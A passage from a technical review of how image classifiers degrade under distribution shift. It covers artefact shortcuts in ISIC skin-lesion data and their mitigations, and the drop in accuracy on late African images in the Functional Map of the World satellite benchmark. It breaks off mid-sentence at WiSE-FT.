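A new clinic may also see diseases that were not in the training data. The 2019 challenge tested this. Its training images covered only eight diagnoses, but entrants had to sort the test images into nine categories, including "none of the others", as listed in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023).

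An ordinary classifier cannot report that a lesion is none of the eight diagnoses it knows, because it always divides a total probability of 100% among those eight. It would therefore score zero on the ninth class, which is for lesions that are none of the eight, and its balanced accuracy over all nine classes could not exceed 8/9, or 88.9%.

A simple remedy is for the model to answer "none of the others" whenever its highest probability is below some threshold, though this also rejects some lesions it would have diagnosed correctly. Suppose it recognises 70% of each of the eight known classes and none of the unknown lesions, for a balanced accuracy of 62.2% over all nine classes. If the threshold discards 5% of its correct answers, the model has to catch more than 28% of the unknown lesions to improve its balanced accuracy. It can do that only if it is less confident about unfamiliar lesions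 than about familiar ones, and no threshold would catch an unfamiliar cancer that the model confidently calls a harmless mole.

### Foundation models and standard networks in 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, depending on the datasets, standard networks still lost an average of about 8 to 58 points on new clinical data, and foundation models lost 16 to 18. These tests changed the diseases or the cameras as well as the clinic, so only part of the loss is due to the clinic.

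The foundation-model figures come from *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026). They compared DermLIP and MONET, both trained on dermatology images with text, with DINOv3, a general image model with no special training in dermatology, and with a ResNet-50 that they trained on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019. They froze each model and fitted a linear probe to its features, first for eight kinds of lesion in the ISIC data and then for seven broad categories of skin disease in SCIN, a collection of American patients' photographs. Most SCIN images show rashes, infections and other conditions that are rare or absent in ISIC.

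| Model | Balanced accuracy, ISIC data | Balanced accuracy, SCIN | Share of above-chance performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ISIC | 0.62 | 0.21 | 14% |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 55% |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 50% |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 48% |

The last column adjusts for the number of categories, since guessing scores 0.125 with eight categories and 0.143 with seven. The foundation models kept about half of their advantage over guessing, and the ISIC-trained network kept almost none.

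The SCIN probes were trained on labelled SCIN images, so their scores don't show how an ISIC classifier would perform at a new site without retraining. Even with local labels, the ISIC-trained features contained little that separated the new diseases. Kunwor and colleagues confirmed this without a classifier by measuring the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space that had the same label. The ResNet-50's share exceeded chance by 0.42 on ISIC, the most of any model, but by only 0.06 on SCIN, compared with 0.23 for DermLIP.

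DINOv3 also beat the ISIC-trained network on SCIN. Kunwor and colleagues suggest that narrow training on cancer images discards details that matter for telling eczema from a fungal infection. This is plausible but unproven, because the models also differ in architecture and in the amount of pretraining data. The ResNet-50's ISIC score may be inflated too. The source data are listed as 35,346 images, the sum of HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, but ISIC 2019 already includes HAM10000, so those images are counted twice. Unless the copies were accounted for when the data were split, some will appear on both sides of the split.

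A few local labels helped the foundation models considerably. With ten labelled images per category, DermLIP reached 0.41 on SCIN, compared with 0.36 with the full training set. More labels should not make a probe worse, so the difference probably comes from noise or a poorly tuned probe. Still, the result suggests that a clinic could start with fewer than a hundred labelled images. The ResNet-50 stayed at 0.19.

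Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, used the same six diagnoses and smartphone photographs at both sites, which comes closer to changing only the clinic. They trained five standard networks and two combinations of them on PAD-UFES-20. Average accuracy was 0.75 on held-out PAD-UFES-20 images and 0.50 on photographs from a university hospital in Recife, also in Brazil. On DDI, a small American collection with a wide range of skin tones, it was 0.17, the same as random guessing among six classes.

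The drop in score depended on which dataset was used for training and which for testing. Networks trained on the Recife photographs scored 0.80 on that dataset and 0.72 on PAD-UFES-20, almost as high as networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 itself. The Recife hospital used an app that checks image quality as the photographs are taken, and its dataset covers more devices and skin tones, which may have made it better for training. However, its 3,401 images show only 200 separately annotated lesions, about 17 images each. If images of the same lesion were in both the training and test sets, the score of 0.80 would be too high, though this would not explain the good result on PAD-UFES-20.

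Networks trained on the Recife data and the better-quality PAD-UFES-20 images had an average accuracy of 0.85 on both Brazilian sources and 0.57 on DDI, which was still not used in training.

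## ISIC skin images grouped by rulers, ink and other artefacts

Researchers can also group ISIC images by the marks and objects that appear around the lesion. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven such artefacts: hair, dark corners left by the dermatoscope's round lens, the bright rim of the contact gel, bubbles in the gel, rulers, ink marks and coloured adhesive patches. Although none of these is part of the lesion, a network may learn to use them if they correlate with the diagnosis in its training data. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* calls this a learned shortcut.

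### How a ruler can predict melanoma

Some dermatologists place a ruler beside a lesion to show its size, or mark its position with ink. If they do this more often with lesions that worry them, rulers and ink will be more common in pictures of melanoma. Suppose 20% of the lesions in a dataset are melanomas, and a ruler appears in 30% of melanoma images and 16% of benign ones. An image with a ruler then has a 32% chance of showing melanoma, compared with 17% for an image without one. The correlation between rulers and melanoma is 0.14, about what researchers have measured in ISIC images.

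Ink marks can cause a classifier to raise more false alarms. One test used two images of each of 130 lesions, one with ink marks and one without. The marks lowered the specificity of a certified commercial network from 84.1% to 45.8%, according to Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, deliberately reproduced the effect. They removed benign images with ink from the ISIC training data and added many copies of the melanoma images with ink. The resulting network had an AUROC of 0.990 on the plain images of the 130 lesions and 0.902 on the marked ones. They then skewed the training data in the same way with rulers, and the AUROC fell from 0.999 on plain test images to 0.831 when rulers were pasted onto them. These results confirm that networks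 learn such shortcuts, but they do not measure how much ordinary ISIC training encourages this, because the researchers chose how strongly to skew the data.

### Scores with the lesion covered

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ISIC images with more and more of the lesion removed. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then hid the outline under a black box, and finally enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the image. They altered the training and test images in the same way. With the largest box, the network still separated melanomas from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.711. Completely black images gave 0.50, which is chance level.

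The box reveals information about the lesion, because it follows the lesion's position and is enlarged if the lesion does not fit. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images.

| What the network sees of the lesion | AUROC, real background | AUROC, averaged background |
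|---|---|---|
| The whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Only its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| A box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| A box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

In the bottom right cell, the images differ only in the size and position of the box, yet the AUROC is about 0.10 above chance. Nearly half of the surprising result with the largest box could therefore come from the box itself. The real background adds another 0.11. The lesion's outline alone gives an AUROC of 0.727, but dermatologists also use a lesion's border and size, so a classifier that relies on the outline is not necessarily using a shortcut.

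These networks were trained on images with the lesion covered, so they could use only the rest of the image. Their scores show that the edges of ISIC images contain clues to the diagnosis, but a network trained on images that show the lesion might not use those clues.

It is also unclear which clues the networks use. In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues labelled the seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and found only modest correlations with malignancy. Networks could detect the artefacts easily, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.98. They may combine several weak clues or, as the researchers thought more likely, use equipment differences that people cannot see.

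### Trap sets, Group DRO and NoiseCrop

Researchers can use a *trap set* to test whether a network that sees the whole image relies on artefacts. They split the images so that an artefact is correlated with melanoma in the training set and with benign lesions in the test set, or the reverse. A network that has learned the artefact then makes systematic errors.

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues built trap sets of adjustable strength from about 20,600 ISIC 2019 images. A bias setting between 0 and 1 is the probability that an image is assigned to the training or test set by the trap rule rather than at random. The table gives each artefact's correlation with melanoma.

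| Artefact | Training, no added bias | Training, full bias | Test, full bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Ruler | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Gel border | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.28 | 0.30 |

The trap split mainly reverses the correlations of dark corners, rulers, gel borders and hair with the diagnosis between training and test. The correlation for gel bubbles hardly changes, and patches are associated with benign lesions in both sets.

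The method has three steps.

1. It sorts the training images into groups by their exact combination of artefacts and their diagnosis. Seven artefacts that are each present or absent give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and two diagnoses double this to 256 possible groups. Just over 90 of them occur in the training data.
2. It trains the network with Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-served group, for instance benign lesions with rulers if the network takes every ruler as a sign of melanoma.
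3. At test time it applies *NoiseCrop*. This procedure finds the lesion's outline, replaces everything outside it with random coloured pixels, and enlarges the lesion to fill the image. The network's training does not change.

The groups depend on artefact labels, but Bissoto and colleagues had hand-made labels for only a small part of the images and used classifiers to infer the rest. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues point out that no expert checked the inferred labels. Their own collection has expert-reviewed labels for 20,211 images, including 19,000 from ISIC 2019. These labels mark an artefact as present even if only one thin hair or ruler mark is visible, so they do not separate faint artefacts from prominent ones.

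At full bias, the AUROC on the trap test was as follows.

| Training | Original test images | With NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 | Just over 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The ERM result with NoiseCrop is the most informative. The network is the same in both columns, so it must already have learned useful features of the lesion from the heavily biased data. On the original images, the artefacts outweighed those features. Suppose a lesion's appearance adds 1 to the log-odds of melanoma, and the absence of a ruler and dark corners subtracts 2. If the log-odds start at zero, the network predicts a 27% chance of melanoma from the whole image and 73% from the lesion alone.

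Group DRO alone raised the AUROC by 0.10, and NoiseCrop alone raised it by at least 0.14. Using both raised it by only 0.16, so they mostly solve the same problem. A developer who can outline lesions reliably can get most of the benefit from NoiseCrop, without artefact labels. But NoiseCrop cannot remove hair or bubbles that lie on the lesion, and it discards the lesion's size.

### The cost at low bias, and tuning on test data

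When the training data had little added bias, Group DRO scored below ERM, and NoiseCrop also lowered performance. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that this harm may be only apparent. With low bias, the artefacts correlate with the labels in similar ways in training and test, so a network that uses them gains accuracy that it would lose elsewhere.

Part of the drop in score may come from losing legitimate information. Sun-damaged skin around a lesion is associated with a higher risk of skin cancer, and melanomas are usually larger than benign lesions. NoiseCrop removes both clues. Trap-set scores cannot be used to separate this loss from the loss of a shortcut, because both lower the score when bias is low.

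The scores also depend on how the settings are chosen. Bissoto and colleagues chose theirs using validation images taken at random from the training data, which had the same misleading correlations. Their method reached 0.77 when they used information from the test data instead. A clinic could tune a network this way only if it already had labelled images showing how its own artefacts differ from those in training, so the scores of 0.68 and 0.74 are the relevant ones for a new site.

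### Tests on PH2, Derm7pt and PAD-UFES-20

The gains were much less consistent on other collections. Bissoto and colleagues tested the same networks on PH2, PAD-UFES-20 and the two halves of Derm7pt, one taken through a dermatoscope and the other with an ordinary camera.

The full pipeline had a consistent advantage only on PAD-UFES-20 and did worse on the other three sets. Group DRO without NoiseCrop improved results on PH2 at every level of training bias. It helped on the ordinary photographs in Derm7pt only when the training data were heavily biased, and it did not help on the dermatoscope images in Derm7pt.

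The artefacts may explain these results. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink marks, both like those in the training data. Derm7pt rarely has dark corners, and its rulers look different. The networks seem to have learned to ignore particular artefacts instead of relying more on the lesion in general. With only four test sets, this remains a hypothesis, and it does not fully explain the gain on Derm7pt's ordinary photographs.

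The poor results with NoiseCrop are more worrying. The random background did not cause similar harm on the biased ISIC test, so unfamiliar noise is probably not the main cause. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the networks had been using other, unlabelled clues in the background. If so, the scores on the unaltered images from PH2 and Derm7pt were also too optimistic.

### Prompts for known and hidden groups

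Two later methods give the network extra information about each group instead of penalising its worst errors. Both use a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A *prompt* is a set of extra tokens that the network learns during training.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *EPVT*, learn one prompt for each of five groups of ISIC images: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers, and clean images. Each group's prompt is a shared prompt P* adjusted by two short lists of numbers, u and v, that belong to that group:

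$$P_m = P^* \odot (u_m v_m^{\top})$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The shared part is trained on every group, and the adjustment has few numbers to fit. For a new image, a small extra network estimates how relevant each group is and mixes the five prompts in those proportions. Many images contain several artefacts, so training also blends pairs of images from different groups.

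*Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PLDG, a method that removes the need for artefact labels. Early in training, PLDG clusters the images by features from the network's first layer, which mostly reflect colour and style, and treats the clusters as groups. On ISIC, the clusters appeared to correspond to ink, dark corners, dark skin and light skin. The paper compares both methods with older ones by AUROC on the four external test sets.

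| Method | Derm7pt, dermatoscope | Derm7pt, ordinary camera | PAD-UFES-20 | PH2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.802 | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Group DRO | 0.826 | 0.729 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.801 |
| CORAL | 0.801 | 0.712 | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.816 |
| EPVT | 0.833 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.925 | 0.844 |
| PLDG | 0.837 | 0.720 | 0.899 | 0.891 | 0.837 |

PLDG nearly matches EPVT without any artefact labels. Most of the improvement over ERM comes from PAD-UFES-20 and PH2, where the 2022 methods also had their clearest gains.

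The gain depends heavily on the baseline. ERM scored 0.826 on PAD-UFES-20 in the 2023 paper but 0.757 in the 2024 paper, although both describe the same type of network and the same training images. PLDG's lead of 0.142 on that set would shrink to 0.073 against the 2023 baseline.

On the trap sets, EPVT beat ERM by 9.4 points and PLDG beat it by 6.1 at full bias, but ERM did better than both at bias levels of 0 and 0.3.

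Yan and colleagues also tested both methods on Camelyon17 and report accuracies at the fifth hospital of 84.3% for PLDG, 86.4% for EPVT and 73.1% for ERM. These results are promising but hard to compare with others. Yan and colleagues don't report variation between seeds, which was very large in the 2021 baselines, and the test set size they give, 33,560 patches, is that of the official in-distribution validation set, not the official test set.

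### Audits and lesion-focus studies in 2026

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a network's output, but a highlighted ruler does not prove that the network uses the ruler for diagnosis. *CAMEO* reports that GradCAM++, a common saliency method, consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of HAM10000 images because the method responds strongly to sharp edges.

*The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (Donde, 2026) tested whether making a network focus on the lesion improves its diagnoses. The baseline network had an F1 score of 0.743 on ISIC 2019. Training first on lesions with a white background and then on ordinary images gave 0.734. Further training of the baseline on a mixture of 75% ordinary and 25% white-background images gave 0.780, but mixtures with 50% and 90% ordinary images gave 0.673 and 0.663 respectively.

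Donde concludes that greater focus on the lesion is associated with better performance, but the evidence is weak. One person judged the saliency maps of 40 images, and with one of the three mapping methods, 17 maps missed the lesion for both the baseline and the best network. Donde also chose the best mixture by F1 score and had no test set from another clinic.

Rahman and colleagues measured how changing a lesion's features affects a classifier's diagnosis. They trained an image generator on ISIC 2020 with seven adjustable inputs, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. They then raised one input from 0 to 1, while keeping the other six and the random starting noise fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's log-odds of melanoma.

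They tested this audit on control classifiers trained to recognise a single known feature, and it failed at first. The images chosen to teach one control to recognise a blue-whitish veil differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the control had probably learned the wrong feature. They then built new controls from pairs of images that differed in the intended feature and were closely matched on the other six. The audit identified the right feature in all 16, compared with 11 for TCAV, an established method that looks for a feature's direction in the network's internal values.

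Raising the pigmentation input increased the log-odds of melanoma in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on HAM10000, by 4.01. Adjusted for scale, the increase was about four times the average response of classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. This supports the NoiseCrop result that ordinary networks learn from the lesion itself. However, raising the pigmentation input also changed other features, especially the veil, so the classifiers were not responding to pigmentation alone.

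Changing only an image's overall colour moved the log-odds by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. Colour varies between cameras and clinics, and none of the seven artefact labels records it. These effects may differ in size on real photographs, because the generated images were only 128 pixels wide and the classifiers separated generated melanomas from benign lesions poorly.

### Does a trap set measure the effect of a new clinic?

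A trap set and a new clinic can both expose a shortcut, but they change the data in different ways. At full bias, dark corners have a correlation of −0.44 with melanoma in the trap set's test data. When the same ISIC images are split at random, no artefact has a correlation stronger than about 0.16 in either direction. At a new clinic, an artefact is more likely to become much more common or much rarer than to reverse its correlation with melanoma so strongly.

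Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) report a real example in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*. They trained networks on HAM10000 images, either whole or with the background removed, and tested each network on images prepared the same way. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test images | Whole images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out HAM10000 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
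| ISIC 2017 | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| PH2 | 63.2% | 84.4% |
| Two German clinics | 75.7% | 71.1% |

Most PH2 images have dark corners. The networks trained on whole images found 95.5% of the melanomas in PH2 but recognised only 30.9% of the harmless moles. When Maron and colleagues cropped the corners off the test images, the networks recognised 65.8% of the harmless moles and still found 93.5% of the melanomas. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.2% to 79.6%.

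The AUROC on PH2 was already 0.894 before cropping, so the networks ranked the lesions well. But the dark corners probably raised the scores of most images and pushed many harmless moles over the threshold. A trap set scored by AUROC would not reveal this kind of failure, because AUROC measures only ranking.

Artefacts do not explain the losses at the other sites. Removing the background barely helped on ISIC 2017 and lowered balanced accuracy at the German clinics, perhaps because the software outlined some lesions badly there. Even on PH2, cropping did not help every network. Networks trained on ISIC 2017 fell from 83.7% to 78.4% because they missed more melanomas.

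A poor score on a trap set is therefore good evidence that a network relies on those artefacts. Doing well on one is much weaker evidence that the network will work at a new clinic, which may have different cameras, patients and diseases as well as unfamiliar artefacts.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to remove information about the camera. They used image dimensions as a rough proxy for the camera and trained the network so that its features no longer revealed it. With ResNeXt-101, this raised the mean AUROC over five external test sets from 0.760 to 0.805, while the best method they report for removing information about rulers gave 0.791. With ResNet-101, the same method of removing camera information lowered the mean from 0.762 to 0.704.

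## Land use by year and continent (Functional Map of the World)

In Functional Map of the World (FMoW), the training images come from every continent, and the test images come from the same continents but later years. Even so, a network that Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013 correctly classified only 32% of African images from 2016 or later, compared with 55% to 59% on the other continents. Later models have narrowed this gap somewhat, but its cause is still unclear.

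### The images and their labels

*Functional Map of the World* (2017) describes a collection of satellite images in 62 categories, including airports, shipyards, zoos, shopping malls, road bridges, and single-unit and multi-unit housing. Its developers wanted between 50 and 100 categories, and searched sources such as OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, and a NATO dictionary of geographic features. They grouped the categories by what a building or piece of land is for, rather than by how it looks. They then chose candidate locations in many parts of the world and asked crowd workers to check that each image showed the intended category. Flooded roads, rubble and construction sites were the hardest to collect, because public maps seldom record when such things were present.

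According to *There is no data like more data* (2021), the collection's 1,047,691 images come in pairs. The developers stored each view once in four or eight wavelength bands, some infrared, and once as an ordinary colour picture. Koh and colleagues used only the 523,846 ordinary colour pictures. They shrank each to 224 by 224 pixels, although the originals can be thousands of pixels wide and show details smaller than a metre.

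Many places appear in several images taken on different dates. The original task was to classify a place from all its images. Koh and colleagues simplified it by treating each image as a separate example.

### The official split

| Part of the data | Period | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before 2013 | 76,863 |
| In-distribution validation | Before 2013 | 11,483 |
| In-distribution test | Before 2013 | 11,327 |
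| Out-of-distribution validation | 2013 to 2015 | 19,915 |
| Out-of-distribution test | 2016 and later | 22,108 |

No place appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. This makes the in-distribution test fairer than the one in Camelyon17, where validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. The early and late test images may show the same place in different years.

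Each combination of the 16 years and five continents (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) is a domain, which makes 80 domains. Koh and colleagues compute the main score, worst-region accuracy, on the late test images. Random guessing among the 62 classes would give an accuracy of 1.6%.

### Accuracy in Africa before 2013 and after 2016

Koh and colleagues started from a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it three times with ERM. The table gives the average accuracies.

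| Continent | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 and later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |

Before 2013, Africa was one of the two continents where the network was most accurate. The official worst-region score fell by 26 points, but that is the difference between accuracy in Europe or Asia in the early period and accuracy in Africa in the late one. Within Africa, accuracy fell by almost 37 points.

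The early African score is based on fairly few images. Africa and Oceania both scored around 70%, so together they can make up at most about 12% of the early test images; with a larger share, the overall accuracy would be higher than 59.7%. Africa's score also varied more between training runs than any other continent's, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. This uncertainty is still far too small to explain a fall of 37 points.

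About one in nine of the late test images, or roughly 2,500, comes from Africa. This follows from the same kind of arithmetic, since the other continents average about 56% accuracy and overall accuracy is 53.0%. If the network had done as well in Africa as in Europe, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 6.7.

Much of the loss in accuracy came after 2015. On validation images from 2013 to 2015, average accuracy was 59.5%, 1.7 points lower than on validation images from before 2013, and accuracy on the worst continent was 48.9%. Average accuracy fell to 48.1% in 2017, the last year of the test data. A developer who checked the network only on the validation images would have expected a much smaller loss.

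### CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

The specialised methods did not help. Standard deviations over three runs are in parentheses.

| Method | Average accuracy, late images | Worst-region accuracy, late images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0 (0.55) | 32.3 (1.25) |
| Group DRO | 52.1 (0.50) | 30.8 (0.81) |
| IRM | 50.8 (0.13) | 30.0 (1.37) |
| CORAL | 50.5 (0.36) | 31.7 (1.24) |

CORAL's average accuracy is clearly lower than ERM's, but their 0.6-point difference on the worst continent is smaller than its standard error of about 1 point.

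Koh and colleagues treated years as the domains for these methods, so Group DRO tried to reduce the loss for the worst year and did not treat Africa separately. Using continents as groups might not have helped either, because Group DRO focuses on the group with the highest training loss and cannot be relied on to help a group on which the model does badly only in later years. Africa probably did not have the highest training loss, since accuracy on other African images from the training years was 69%.

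Fish, the method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), favours changes to the network that reduce the loss in several domains at once. Each of the 80 combinations of year and continent was treated as a domain. Fish had the highest worst-region accuracy of the methods compared, but ERM had the highest average accuracy.

The mixed-to-test control, which added late images to the training set, worked much better. It raised worst-region accuracy to 48.6%, average accuracy on the late images from 53.0% to 57.4%, and accuracy on the 2017 images from 48.1% to 54.3%. Average accuracy on the early images fell by only 0.7 points.

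This shows that a DenseNet can do much better on late African images, but not whether it needed newer images or more images of the right kind from Africa. The late data contain many images of African homes, which are rare in the early data, so the mixed training set probably had more of them. Adding late images from every continent except Africa could separate the two effects.

### A different mix of buildings

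A network's accuracy on a continent depends on which buildings appear there. If π_y is the share of images in class y and a_y is the network's accuracy on that class, overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_y \pi_y \, a_y.$$

In an invented example, a network recognises 70% of sports grounds and 30% of single-unit homes. If three-quarters of the images show sports grounds and a quarter show homes, its accuracy is

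$$0.75 \times 70\% + 0.25 \times 30\% = 60\%.$$

If the shares are reversed, its accuracy is

$$0.25 \times 70\% + 0.75 \times 30\% = 40\%.$$

Accuracy falls by 20 points although both kinds of place look the same as before and the network recognises each as well as before.

Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift of this kind explains part of the loss in Africa, because African images have a different mix of classes from images elsewhere. But a permanent difference cannot explain why accuracy within Africa fell so far. Either the mix within Africa must have changed over time, or the classes themselves must have become harder to recognise.

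Koh and colleagues compared the mix of classes before and after 2013 for all continents together and found no similarly large change. Only about a ninth of the late test images come from Africa, so a large change there could be hard to see in the worldwide totals. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, counted the African images separately and found that a large number of single-unit and multi-unit homes appear in the late data.

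Whether this is enough to explain the fall depends on how much harder homes are to recognise. With the 70% and 30% of the invented example, the share of the easier class would have to fall from 98% to 6% to lower accuracy from 69.1% to 32.3%. If the network recognised 80% of the easier class and 10% of the harder one, that share would only have to fall from 84% to 32%.

Accuracy does vary a great deal between the 62 classes, as Li and colleagues found. They also estimated the loss on the hardest possible subpopulation of the early images. Let Z be the characteristics that define a subpopulation, such as continent and year, and let μ(Z) be the average loss among images with those characteristics. For a subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, the worst average loss is

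$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big],$$

where Q runs over all subpopulations of that size. With α at 10%, for example, W_α is the average of μ(Z) over the hardest tenth of the data. When Li and colleagues defined subpopulations by continent and year alone, the worst case was comparatively mild. It became much worse when they added the class. In the early data, an unfavourable mix of classes could therefore do far more harm than an unfavourable mix of continents and years.

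To measure the role of the class mix in Africa directly, one would need the network's accuracy on each class there in both periods. With a prime for the later period, the change in accuracy divides exactly into

$$A' - A = \sum_y (\pi'_y - \pi_y)\, a_y \; + \; \sum_y \pi'_y \,(a'_y - a_y).$$

The sum with the changed shares π is the effect of the new mix of classes, and the sum with the changed accuracies a is the effect of the network's lower accuracy on the same classes. In the invented example, the new mix accounts for all 20 points. Neither Koh and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report accuracy by class in Africa for both periods. Label shift is a plausible partial explanation, but their results don't show whether it accounts for 5 of the 37 points or 30.

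### Few images, new satellites and change on the ground

Africa has few training images, but Oceania has even fewer, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Accuracy in Oceania fell by almost 11 points, more than in Asia, Europe or the Americas, but it was still the highest of any continent on the late images. A shortage of images therefore doesn't fully explain the result in Africa. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and roads in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data. If so, a network could learn to recognise an Australian suburb from American ones, but it would have fewer similar images from elsewhere to help it with Africa.

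New satellites are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, since there was no sudden fall when WorldView-3 entered service. That satellite also photographs every continent, but accuracy fell more than ten times as far in Africa as in Asia or Europe. A new sensor could explain this only if it changed African images much more than others, or if it took a much larger share of the later images in Africa than elsewhere.

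Koh and colleagues also suggest that Africa may have changed more than other continents between 2002 and 2018. New housing could look different from the housing in the training data, even though it has the same label. One could test this on places that appear in both the early and the late test images. If the network recognised a place in 2010 but failed on it in 2017, the cause would be a change in the place or in how the satellite photographed it. If it did equally well on these places in both years, the drop in accuracy must come from places that are only in the late data. Koh and colleagues do not report this comparison.

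The late data could contain different places because of how people collected the images, even if Africa itself changed little. The dates in FMoW show when a satellite took each picture, not when a building went up. Li and colleagues note that data collection is often biased against Africa. If the early African images mostly show airports and other large sites, and ordinary homes enter the collection only later, the mix of classes changes and the network faces a new kind of image, even if the homes are decades old. More frequent retraining would help only if the new training images covered such homes.

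Africa is also a broad category, and an accuracy of 32% for the whole continent could combine countries where the network works fairly well with others where it nearly always fails. This matters to anyone who wants to use a model in one country, and it is a separate problem from having no training data for that country. *OT on the Map* (2026) groups FMoW images by country instead, because countries within a continent vary so much, and uses the 25 countries or regions with the most training images.

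### Dividing the average drop into parts

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a way to attribute parts of a drop in accuracy to different causes. They applied it to the drop in average accuracy on FMoW between the early and late periods.

They first describe each image by its features z, the list of numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. A simple classifier then learns to tell early from late images by these features. Features that it cannot confidently assign to either period are common to both. Cai and colleagues use its predictions to reweight the images of each period towards a shared distribution S, whose density is

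$$s(z) \propto \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z) + q(z)}.$$

Here p and q are the densities of the features in the early and late images. The density s is high only where both p and q are high. If P and Q are the early and late distributions, and R_P(z) and R_Q(z) are the error rates on early and late images with features z, the total increase in errors is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{familiar but harder images}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{same features, more errors}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar images}}.$$

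The middle part compares early and late images for which the network computes similar features. It is large if those features go with different classes in the late images than in the early ones, which is a concept shift in the network's features.

Cai and colleagues compared ERM with DANN, a domain adaptation method that also trains on unlabelled late images. Like ADDA in the skin-lesion tests, DANN makes the features of the two domains hard to tell apart. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

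| Part of the drop | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder images | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Same features, more errors | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

With ERM, more than 60% of the drop comes from images from later years whose features were rare in training, and almost none from familiar features that now indicate another class. The obvious remedy is to label some of the unfamiliar images and train on them, and the large gains in the mixed-to-test comparison are consistent with this.

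DANN made the features of late images resemble those of early images, as intended, but the total drop hardly changed. Many late images now had the same features as early images of a different class. For example, if a new kind of housing estate had features unlike any in the training data, DANN might move them close to those of early schools, and the network would then classify the estate as a school. Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to feature matching applies here because the mix of classes differs between the periods, so the features should differ too.

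These results cover the average drop, and Cai and colleagues say that their method does not apply directly to a worst-group score. A problem confined to Africa could change the average too little to notice. The estimate of −0.04 has a standard error of 0.40, so the true effect could be as large as about 0.7 points. If all of that came from Africa, which has about a ninth of the weight in the average, the effect there would be 6 or 7 points.

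The method also does not show what role label shift plays. If homes become more common, so do their visual features, and the resulting errors can fall among either the familiar but harder images or the unfamiliar ones.

### Fine-tuned CLIP models

CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million web images with text, can classify satellite images without training on FMoW. It compares each image with phrases such as "satellite photo of a zoo" and picks the closest match. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy is notably low when used this way. Researchers therefore usually fine-tune it by continuing its training on the FMoW training images.

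Li and colleagues tested a version called WiSE-FT, which averages each of the network's weights θ before and after fine-tuning:

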